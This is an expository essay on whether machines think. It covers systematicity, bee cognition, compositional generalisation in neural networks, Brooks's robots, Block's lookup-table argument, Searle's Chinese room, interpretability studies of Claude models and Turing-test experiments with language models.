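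Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn described a similar pattern in 1988 and called it systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can change places. They were describing a fact about minds that a theory of the mind had to explain, whereas Evans was stating what it takes to have a concept. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought systematicity counted against neural networks, since nothing in a network's design guarantees that if it can think one of these thoughts, it can also think the other.

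According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that networks cannot, in principle, support this kind of structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim in their article was slightly weaker. They allowed that a network might support it by implementing a system of symbols, but said that the explanation would then lie in the symbols.

### Counting possible thoughts

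Recombination can add a lot to breadth of content. For example, a creature with ideas of ten people and ten properties, such as being tired or hungry, could think a hundred different thoughts if it could pair each person with each property.

| What the creature can combine | Calculation | Possible thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Each person with one fixed property | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Any person with any property | 10 × 10 | 100 |
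| Any two people with any of ten relations, such as "is taller than" | 10 × 10 × 10 | 1,000 |
| Any person with a belief about any earlier thought | no fixed number of steps | no upper limit |

The thousand includes thoughts that relate a person to themselves, such as the thought that Anna is taller than Anna. Adding the hundred property thoughts gives 1,100. If the creature also has the idea of believing, it can think that any of the ten people believes any one of these, which adds 10 × 1,100 = 11,000 thoughts about beliefs. It can have another 110,000 about beliefs about beliefs, and each further layer multiplies the number by ten. In practice memory runs out after a few layers, but the rule for building the thoughts doesn't limit the number of layers.

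The count depends partly on which combinations make sense. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that a person can think even an absurd thought such as "Julius Caesar is a prime number." Anyone who disagrees would have to leave such combinations out of the count.

More importantly, a large number of thoughts may have very little variety. A calculator with an eight-digit display can add any of 100 million whole numbers to any other, but all 10 quadrillion sums are about numbers. A creature with just a hundred thoughts about people's moods, health and friendships would have greater breadth of content. The number of thoughts also doesn't measure what a creature can do with them, which is breadth of process, or whether it can tell which are true.

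### How far bees can recombine

Peter Carruthers argued in 2009 that bees pass a weak version of Evans's test. Keijzer notes that Carruthers, like many other philosophers, had earlier repeated the *Sphex* story. His case for bees rests largely on how they navigate and communicate. A honeybee that has found food performs a waggle dance on the comb. The angle of the dance's straight run indicates the food's direction relative to the sun, and the duration of the run indicates the distance. Bees can represent the same kind of food in many places. They also dance for water and possible nest sites, so they can represent different things at the same place.

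In Carruthers's weak version, each of a creature's ideas must combine with some of its other ideas, but not necessarily all. He thought this was enough to show that a thought has separate parts. In the example above, if each of the ten people could be combined with only three of the ten properties, there would be 30 possible thoughts instead of 100, but it would still be odd to describe those 30 as unrelated wholes.

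Some evidence for a richer inner life in bees has not held up. The biologist James Gould reported that bees ignored dances advertising food in the middle of a lake, as if they had checked the location against a mental map and found it implausible. In 2008 Margaret Wray and colleagues found that bees did not reject such dances. This does not affect Carruthers's argument about combinations, which requires only that bees represent a variety of places and things.

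Camp argued in 2009 that having concepts is a matter of degree. She considered both how widely a creature can recombine its ideas and how far it can use them independently of what is in front of it. Bees do fairly well on the second measure, since a dance concerns food that is out of sight. But a bee dances because it has just come back from somewhere useful, whereas a person can imagine a lake full of nectar for no reason, or while planning something years ahead.

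Camp's approach fits the evidence better than a single pass-or-fail test. The dance can indicate thousands of places, but it mostly conveys where to find something the colony needs. Bees may also combine ideas from different subjects, since some experiments suggest that they find food by the number of landmarks they have passed, which would connect number with place. But nobody has shown that a bee can apply number, sameness and place to anything it can recognise, as Evans's constraint would require.

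### Recombination in neural networks

Researchers can test networks more directly than bees, because they can control every example a network learns from. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out written commands. The networks learned "jump" by itself, along with commands such as "walk twice" and "look twice". They then almost always failed to carry out "jump twice", as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted.

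In 2023 the same two researchers got a very different result by changing the training. They gave a network a long series of small artificial languages, and the meanings of the words changed from one language to the next. The network had to work out each language from a few examples and then combine its words in new ways. People did a similar task with nonsense words. If "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant doing something three times, then "dax fep" meant three red circles. People were right about 81% of the time, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. It still failed on a separate test that required longer outputs than any in its training.

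This disproved the idea that an ordinary network cannot recombine what it has learned. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still make the weaker point that the ability came from special training, not the network's design. Two papers from 2025 suggest that special training may be unnecessary if the examples are varied enough. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that standard networks learned to handle new combinations as their size and training data grew, provided the training covered enough of the possible tasks.

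*The Coverage Principle*, by Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, shows how demanding that condition can be. Their networks had to chain two facts, using the answer to the first as part of the question for the second. The number of training examples required grew at least as fast as the square of the number of symbols, so ten times as many symbols required at least a hundred times as many examples. Making the networks 20 times larger did not reduce the requirement. These were small networks that the researchers trained themselves. Such a test is harder to run on a large language model, because its training text may already contain the supposedly new combination.

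A network, like a bee, may therefore be able to recombine some ideas but not others. If it has learned ten objects and ten properties, it may handle anywhere from 10 to 100 combinations, and only testing will show how many.

### Brooks's insect-like robots

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took insects as a model for machines. Earlier robots such as Shakey, which researchers in California built in the late 1960s, used their sensors to update an internal model of their surroundings, planned their actions and then carried them out. Shakey was extremely slow, even in rooms prepared for it. Brooks wanted robots that could cope with ordinary places full of furniture and people. He pointed out that far more time had passed between the first single cells and the first insects than between the first insects and the first humans, and concluded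 that moving about and perceiving were the harder part of intelligence.

He built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors by itself:

1. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. If something came close, the robot moved away.
2. The next layer made it wander by choosing a new direction every so often. The lowest layer went on working, so the robot wandered without collisions.
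3. A further layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, overriding the wandering when necessary.

No layer had a complete model of the room, and no central program directed the robots' actions. One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its parts coordinated mostly by sensing changes in their surroundings. For example, the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, without needing a signal that the arm had found a can.

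This gave Herbert a different kind of breadth from programs such as MYCIN, which dealt only with blood infections and worked from descriptions that people gave it. Herbert could deal with whatever it met in a corridor, but it treated most things simply as obstacles. Its layers shared no idea of a can, so it could not connect cans with places, owners or past events. By Evans's standard it had no concepts at all, although Brooks saw that as a strength because the robot managed without them.

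Critics accepted that the method worked for simple behaviour but doubted that it would scale up to high-level thought. The title of David Kirsh's 1991 article, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, expresses this doubt. A robot controlled by what it currently senses can manage as long as it can sense everything it needs to know. But people often act on things that are absent, such as a shop in another town or a meeting next week, and adding more layers of reflexes doesn't give a robot a way to represent them.

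Later robots largely support the critics' view. Brooks's own student Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that remembered landmarks and could find its way back to them, although she kept its map spread across many small units, in keeping with his approach. Other roboticists put a planning program on top of fast reactive layers. Brooks turned to a humanoid robot, Cog, in 1993, but it never came close to human-level thought.

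His methods did better in simpler work. iRobot, a company he co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early models cleaned by spiralling, following walls and changing direction when they bumped into something. In 2015 iRobot added a camera and a map so that the machine could track which parts of the floor it had not yet reached.

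## The lookup table: broad behaviour without varied thinking

Brooks's robots did a few simple things by running several simple processes at once. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could talk sensibly about anything using only one process, which was to look up its next line in a list. He concluded that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If he was right, even unlimited variety in what a machine says does not prove that it thinks.

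### How the machine works

The machine converses by typed messages for an hour. In advance, a very large team of programmers writes down every conversation that people could type in that time in which one party's remarks all make sense. English has a limited number of words and people can only type so fast, so the list is finite. The machine uses it like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
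3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

To keep the replies consistent, Block suggested that the programmers write whatever his Aunt Bertha would say.

Suppose the judge mentions that her sister is older than her brother and her brother is older than she is. She then asks which of them is the youngest, and the machine types "You are." A person would have to compare the ages, but the machine only matches her sentences to a stored conversation, in which a programmer worked out the answer long ago. If she asks half an hour later what she said about her brother, the machine gets that right too, since the only stored conversations that still match are those that began with her remark. Matching alone produces apparent inference and memory,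 and it could equally produce apparent planning or a sense of humour.

The machine therefore has almost no breadth of process. The General Problem Solver could handle only a few kinds of puzzle, but it searched for solutions. Block's machine could chat about those puzzles and everything else just by looking up replies. Its breadth of content is also doubtful. Countless entries mention spiders, but nothing connects them, so it is hard to find anything in the machine that could count as its idea of a spider.

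### Why Block thought it was unintelligent

Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity, but he thought anyone who knew how it worked would see that it had no intelligence. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

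Block compared the lookup machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until we learn his method. One objection is that every program's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block replied that a machine built to learn and solve problems for itself would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun.

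Block thought the machine's basic problem was that its processing lacked a certain richness, though he admitted that he could not say exactly what this richness was. An identical machine that came into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow intelligence from, would in his view be just as unintelligent. He did not require the processing to resemble ours. If we met Martians who behaved as we do but whose minds worked on quite different principles, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

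*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. For example, the machine cannot discuss any event that took place after the programmers finished. Block had already considered this example and answered that an intelligent castaway might also know nothing of the last twenty-five years, so ignorance of recent events does not distinguish the machine from an intelligent person.

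### The size of the table

Nobody could build this machine. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible strings of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, which is about 10²²⁰ strings for every atom.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't shrink the table enough, because the judge can type anything and only the machine's replies have to make sense. Block also described a smaller table that stores just one reply to each possible remark. If the judge types 50 of the 100 words, that table still needs 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, branches. Even 27 words from the judge would require 10⁸¹ branches, ten for every atom in the observable universe.

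Dennett objected on these grounds when Block presented an early version of the paper in 1978. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without needing resources that explode in this way. Newell and Simon, two of the founders of AI, similarly thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid this explosion. A planner that considers ten options at every step faces ten times as many possibilities with each further step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, programs such as the General Problem Solver used rules of thumb to ignore unpromising branches.

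The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed the objection in 2007. He argued that if a machine's storage did not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, it could pass a long, unpredictable test only if it had a general ability to respond sensibly. A machine that stored replies to 10⁸⁰ of the 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences in the example above would be prepared for only one sequence in 10⁷⁰. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2011 that philosophers should pay attention to the difference between exponential and slower growth. Each extra word from the judge makes the table up to 1,000 times bigger, whereas a person can go on talking with the same brain.

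Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes such a claim. He added that Dennett's amendment sets a condition on how a machine produces its answers, so anyone who accepts it already accepts psychologism. The amendment also might not exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in someone's body could predict what that person would type. It could predict a second hour by solving the same equations again, without a combinatorial explosion. Block doubted that such a computer would be doing the person's thinking.

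These replies succeed against the definition, but they don't affect Shieber and Aaronson's point about machines that people could actually build. If a real machine talks sensibly at length about whatever comes up, we can be sure that it isn't using a complete table, though it may still be using simpler tricks. Block noted that people in long conversations often misread, ramble or lose interest. A machine that only had to match an ordinary person might manage with a small table and some stock evasions. A more demanding conversation therefore rules out more of these tricks.

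### How Searle's argument differs

Searle's Chinese room also gives perfect answers, supposedly without understanding. Searle was thinking of programs more sophisticated than Block's table, though readers easily imagine the man's rulebook as such a table. His examples included Roger Schank's programs, which answered questions about stories by using a stored outline of how something like a restaurant visit usually goes. Given a story in which a customer was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story did not include that detail. Searle allowed the program to be as elaborate as anyone liked. He even imagined one that copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and argued that a man carrying out its steps would still understand no Chinese.

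Searle answered the systems reply, which says that the whole room understands Chinese, by imagining that the man memorises everything in it. His critics can respond that the man's head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike, because the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. His critics dispute this description of the Chinese system.

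According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because its symbols have no connection with anything outside it. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for a hamburger could be connected with seeing and picking up hamburgers. Searle said that people who give this reply already concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined the man inside the robot, where some of his Chinese symbols come from the camera and others move the arms, though the man knows neither fact. The systems reply applies here too, because the robot might understand something that a part of it does not. Supporters of the robot reply might have to accept that a computer without a body understands nothing, however well it talks.

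Block used a similar example. He imagined a robot double of a person, controlled by a tiny man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing that person's psychology. When someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the man deduces that the person would make the sound "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it. Block doubted that the robot was thinking, but he warned that intuitions about little men are easy to manipulate. He disagreed with Searle's general conclusion and held that some systems of this kind would be intelligent, depending on whether their internal states affected one another as ours do.

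| System | Block | Searle |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup machine | Not intelligent, because its processing is too simple | Understands nothing, because it only manipulates symbols |
| A program that infers and plans | May be intelligent, depending on how its internal states affect one another | Understands nothing, however varied the program is |
| A Martian whose mind works differently from ours | Intelligent | May understand, if its body has powers equivalent to those of a brain |

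Evidence that a computer infers and plans could therefore persuade Block that it was intelligent, but it would not persuade Searle.

### How language models produce their answers

A large language model is far too small to be a complete lookup table. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, occupies two trillion bytes. A 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10¹⁵ five-word strings, so the model could not store even one byte for each. But it could still rely heavily on memorised associations, as a machine with a small table and some tricks would, and finding out whether it does requires looking inside it.

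In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified patterns of activity in the model that corresponded to recognisable ideas and traced how these patterns influenced one another. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the pattern for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a weaker, direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both inference and a memorised association.

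The same study found the model planning a rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated the idea of a rabbit before it began the second line, then ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used another method, mostly on the later model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model passes text through a series of layers. For each word or piece of a word, it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The researchers calculated how a small change to the list at a given layer would affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged the results over a thousand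 texts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is the list at the chosen layer, h_final is the list at the final layer for the same or a later word, and E means the average. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves what the model is generally ready to output. Using J, the researchers could find the part of the list associated with a particular word, such as "spider", and swap it for the part associated with another.

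| Task | Swap | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Complete a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the same passage | Spanish → French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

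Neither "spider" nor "ant" appeared in the question about legs or in the answers. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model. To check whether the "spider" part already contained the answer, 8, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. They found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. In the couplet, changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it, which shows that the model had been writing towards the ending.

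They also made the same swap, from France to China, in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed accordingly. A lookup table would not allow this, because its entries about France have no common part to swap. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between numbers worked least often. Some of the failures may be failures of measurement, because the method can detect only ideas that have a single-word name in the model's vocabulary and cannot show how the model connects one idea with another.

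The Spanish passage suggests that a model uses at least two kinds of process. The part that the researchers swapped affected the model's answers to questions about the language, but not its ability to keep writing Spanish. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active word-related parts at each position. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text or pick the odd one out, but it became much worse at reasoning in several steps, translating, summarising and writing sonnets. It did better on mathematical problems if it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

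Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's models, which is a reason to want outside checks. The company published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the work a landmark. They developed the theory that inspired it, in which the brain makes a few pieces of information at a time available to all its specialised systems. They also list differences from people, including the model's lack of a lasting memory of its own past, a gap in breadth of process that greater skill at inference would not fill.

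### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A model that can reason in several steps may not be able to continue for many more. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was a river crossing much like the General Problem Solver's. Another was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. N discs take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so three discs take at least 7 and ten take at least 1,023.

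Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with similar models that do not. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, even though they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers took the collapse in performance as evidence of a fundamental limit.

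*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests had mistaken limits on how much a model could write out for limits on its reasoning. It noted that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution, and reported that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and later said he had meant the paper as a joke.

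Including impossible puzzles was a mistake, but the limit on output length explains only part of the collapse. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs would need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. Ten discs would need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the two disputed tests later in 2025. Their models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs of travellers once the puzzles were possible, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs.

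A model's score can collapse suddenly without a sudden change in how the model works, because small errors compound over many moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake. At 99%, its chance is about 3 in 100,000. Compounding errors cannot explain why the models wrote less working on the hardest puzzles, but they do show that a model can score zero while getting most steps right. The scores apply only to models from early 2025.

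Block's machine would never make a mistake in a puzzle that fitted into its hour, so failing at long puzzles does not make a model more like it. The puzzles measured depth and showed real limits in it, but a process can be unreliable and still be reasoning. A student who knows how to do long division, for example, may still get a very long one wrong.

### Form, meaning and understanding

Experiments can show which processes a model uses, but whether those processes amount to thinking depends on what thinking requires. The linguist Emily Bender has argued that no amount of processing would give language models access to meaning. In 2020, she and Alexander Koller defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between these forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that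 a model that learns only from form cannot learn meaning, because it never has access to what speakers intend to communicate.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a very clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded islanders. It studies the patterns in their messages and learns to impersonate one of the islanders. Then the other writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so they thought it would have nothing useful to say.

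A language model is better prepared, because it has learned from many descriptions of bears, sticks and emergencies. Many models also learn from images or from whether their code ran properly, whereas Bender and Koller's argument was only about learning from form. But a good answer to the islander would not refute them, since they could say the model had merely seen more text. Their argument depends on whether words can get their meaning from their relations to other words. People learn about Julius Caesar that way, although they already know from experience what a person is.

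In 2021 Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together pieces of language according to probability, without any reference to meaning. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers write in the external commentary that the findings from experiments inside models point strongly away from the idea that the models only repeat learned associations. The swap from France to China supports this view, because the model used the new idea appropriately in answering several questions. But "capital", "language" and "continent" are also words, so the swap doesn't show that anything in the model is about China itself. Bender and Searle can therefore accept all of these results and keep their conclusions.

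The results matter much more to someone who accepts Hauser's account. On that account, inferring and planning are kinds of thinking, so a model thinks, at least a little, if it infers that the animal is a spider or plans a rhyme. People can still disagree, as they do over the adding machine, about whether a machine that goes through the right steps literally infers anything.

People who believe that thinking requires conscious experience need a different kind of evidence. Gurnee and colleagues studied access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech, and they take no position on whether the model feels anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a blog post about the work, concludes that it doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Butlin and his co-authors think the findings should make people modestly more inclined to believe that language models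 are conscious. They add, citing a 2026 article by Block, that consciousness may require living cells. Swapping one concept for another couldn't test that possibility, because the model runs on the same chips before and after.

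## The imitation game: from Turing's test to the claim that it has been won

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes gave two tests for telling a person from a machine built to look and move like one, the first of which was speech. He allowed that a machine might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place and cry out in pain if you touched it in another. But he thought it could never vary its words to respond sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest people can.

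The second test covered action in general. A machine might do some things better than any of us, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others and so reveal that it acted without understanding. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, but he thought a machine would need a specific arrangement of parts for each action. He concluded that no machine could, for practical purposes, have enough parts to cope with everything in life as we do.

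Both tests require breadth for a machine to count as thinking at all. But Descartes assumed that a machine needs something separate for each situation. That is true of Block's lookup table, but Turing's universal machine can do new work with the same parts by running a new program. This removes Descartes's main ground for thinking that no machine could be versatile enough, though it doesn't show that a machine could have reason.

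### Turing's game

Turing brought back the test of conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), but he drew a different conclusion from a machine's failure. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. If the interrogator was wrong as often as before, the machine would have played as well as the man. In the version most people now use, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

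Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss. The interrogator may bring up any subject, so the game can test knowledge and reasoning as well as fluency. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, then takes half a minute to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is off by 100. He expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose, because quick and perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

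A machine could therefore fail by being too good at something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that machines at least as smart as people might still be unable to mimic them, so failing the test does not even show that a machine's thought is below the human level. Turing accepted that machines might think very differently from people, but he thought this would not matter if a machine played the game well.

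Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular people, notes that he gave these figures as a forecast, not as a standard for passing. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time can still tell the machine from the person fairly well, since one who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time.

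People have often confused the two. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of the judges in five-minute chats. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and gaps in knowledge. Turing's forecast had already failed by then, since interrogators at the 2000 Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, identified the machines every time. Turing had been more cautious in a 1952 radio discussion, when he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

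### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the best-known Turing tests of language models. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an experiment in which each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was human. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but they took real humans for humans 67% of the time, so GPT-4 had not matched people. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns whatever someone types into a question, passed as human only 22% of the time.

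Their next experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), was closer to Turing's game because each judge compared a machine directly with a person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website that pays research participants. Each judge had five minutes to chat with both partners on a split screen. Some models received only a brief instruction that they were in a Turing test. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

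A peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a replication with 205 new participants and 15 minutes of conversation. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, gives these results:

| System | Persona prompt | Time | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
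| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

Each game had one person and one machine, so judges who could not tell them apart would pick the machine as the human about half the time. When GPT-4.5 had the persona prompt, judges picked it significantly more often than the real person. Without the prompt, they picked GPT-4.5 and LLaMa well under half the time. Even then, they correctly identified GPT-4.5 only 64% of the time and LLaMa 62%, so both models fulfilled Turing's forecast, 25 years later than he predicted.

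The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without teaching the model any mathematics, history or logic, so the score must depend heavily on something other than how well a model thinks. GPT-4o's score also suggests this, because it was about the same as ELIZA's even though GPT-4o can discuss almost any subject and write working programs and ELIZA can do neither.

The judges' reasons help to explain these results. Most judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to choose as human a partner who made small typing errors, didn't know about some topic or answered directly without sounding formal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that these traits are not the kind of problem-solving intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind. He adds that the models could appear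 human but were worse at figuring out what it would take to do so.

### A longer test in Finland

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because models learn from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human participants received and had it write its own instructions for playing a human, rather than writing a persona themselves. This is relevant to Bergen's remark because the model had to work out what would seem human.

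Thirty-six judges each played one game with no time limit. In every round, the judge sent the same question to a person and to the model, compared the two answers and guessed which was the person's. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed under the criterion that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance, which was that the judges' accuracy would not differ significantly from chance.

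That standard is easier to meet with few judges. Subtracting the judges' wrong answers from their right ones and dividing by the total gives a score of 0.03. But the margin of error runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the top of that range judges would be right about two-thirds of the time. The games were also less searching than their length suggests, since they lasted between 30 and 100 minutes but averaged only about five questions.

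Half of the judges first looked at language, especially colloquial Finnish, which misled them more often than it helped. Questions that drew on known weaknesses of language models worked better. A different set of judges might therefore have identified the same model as a machine, and Segersven and Henttonen note that other versions of the test have had different results. They regard passing the test as a sign that a system can be taken for a member of a particular community. In earlier research of this kind, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Their difficulty doesn't show that they were less intelligent, which is another reason not to treat failure as evidence of a low level of thinking.

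### The argument in *Nature*

Turing's article also contains a general argument for judging intelligence by behaviour. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can check this in other people either, and that we normally follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. In their *Nature* commentary of February 2026, Chen and colleagues relied on a similar comparison. Their argument goes roughly like this:

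1. Humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it, although no exact threshold separates the two.
2. We decide whether another person has it from their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without examining their brain.
3. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates as a system succeeds at more demanding things.
4. Large language models have already provided more evidence than we require of an individual person.
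5. Unless we hold machines to a higher standard, we should conclude that these models have general intelligence.

This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. A student who solves one hard problem may have seen the answer before, but that becomes less plausible as the student solves a wider variety of problems. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues cited GPT-4.5's 73% along with gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models had helped mathematicians prove, and scientific hypotheses that experiments had confirmed.

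They claimed that language models had met the conversational and expert tiers of their three tiers of evidence, and they did not think that general intelligence required the third, superhuman tier. As Johnson explains, they also did not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either, or a humanlike way of working, since other kinds of mind may lack it.

The conversational tier is weak evidence because the Turing test scores depended so much on a persona. The expert tier is stronger evidence because a persona's slang and typing errors do not help a machine prove a theorem. It is also closer to Descartes's second test, although Descartes would have wanted a machine to cope with all of life, including situations that require physical movement.

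### Whether it matters how the machine was built

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the comparison between people and machines leaves out relevant information. In a comment on Daily Nous, he cites the lookup table to show that good answers do not prove intelligence. He argues that we attribute intelligence to other people because we think they produce their behaviour much as we do. We know they have human brains and went to school. We also know that engineers built language models, and he thinks it would be irrational to ignore this.

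Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A quick look is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making things that looked like apples. He would trust the inference more for a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved.

Maudlin is right that such knowledge is evidence and that using it is not prejudice, but there is other evidence too. Someone worried about fake apples can cut one open, and researchers have begun to look inside language models in a similar way. If a model answers a question about spiders by first activating the idea of a spider, its method has something in common with ours, whoever built it. On the same site, the philosopher Cameron Buckner cites experiments of this kind as good evidence that models carry out recognisable algorithms. Maudlin could still say that the resemblance is too slight,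 but the disagreement would then be about how much resemblance is enough, which the machine's origin would not settle.

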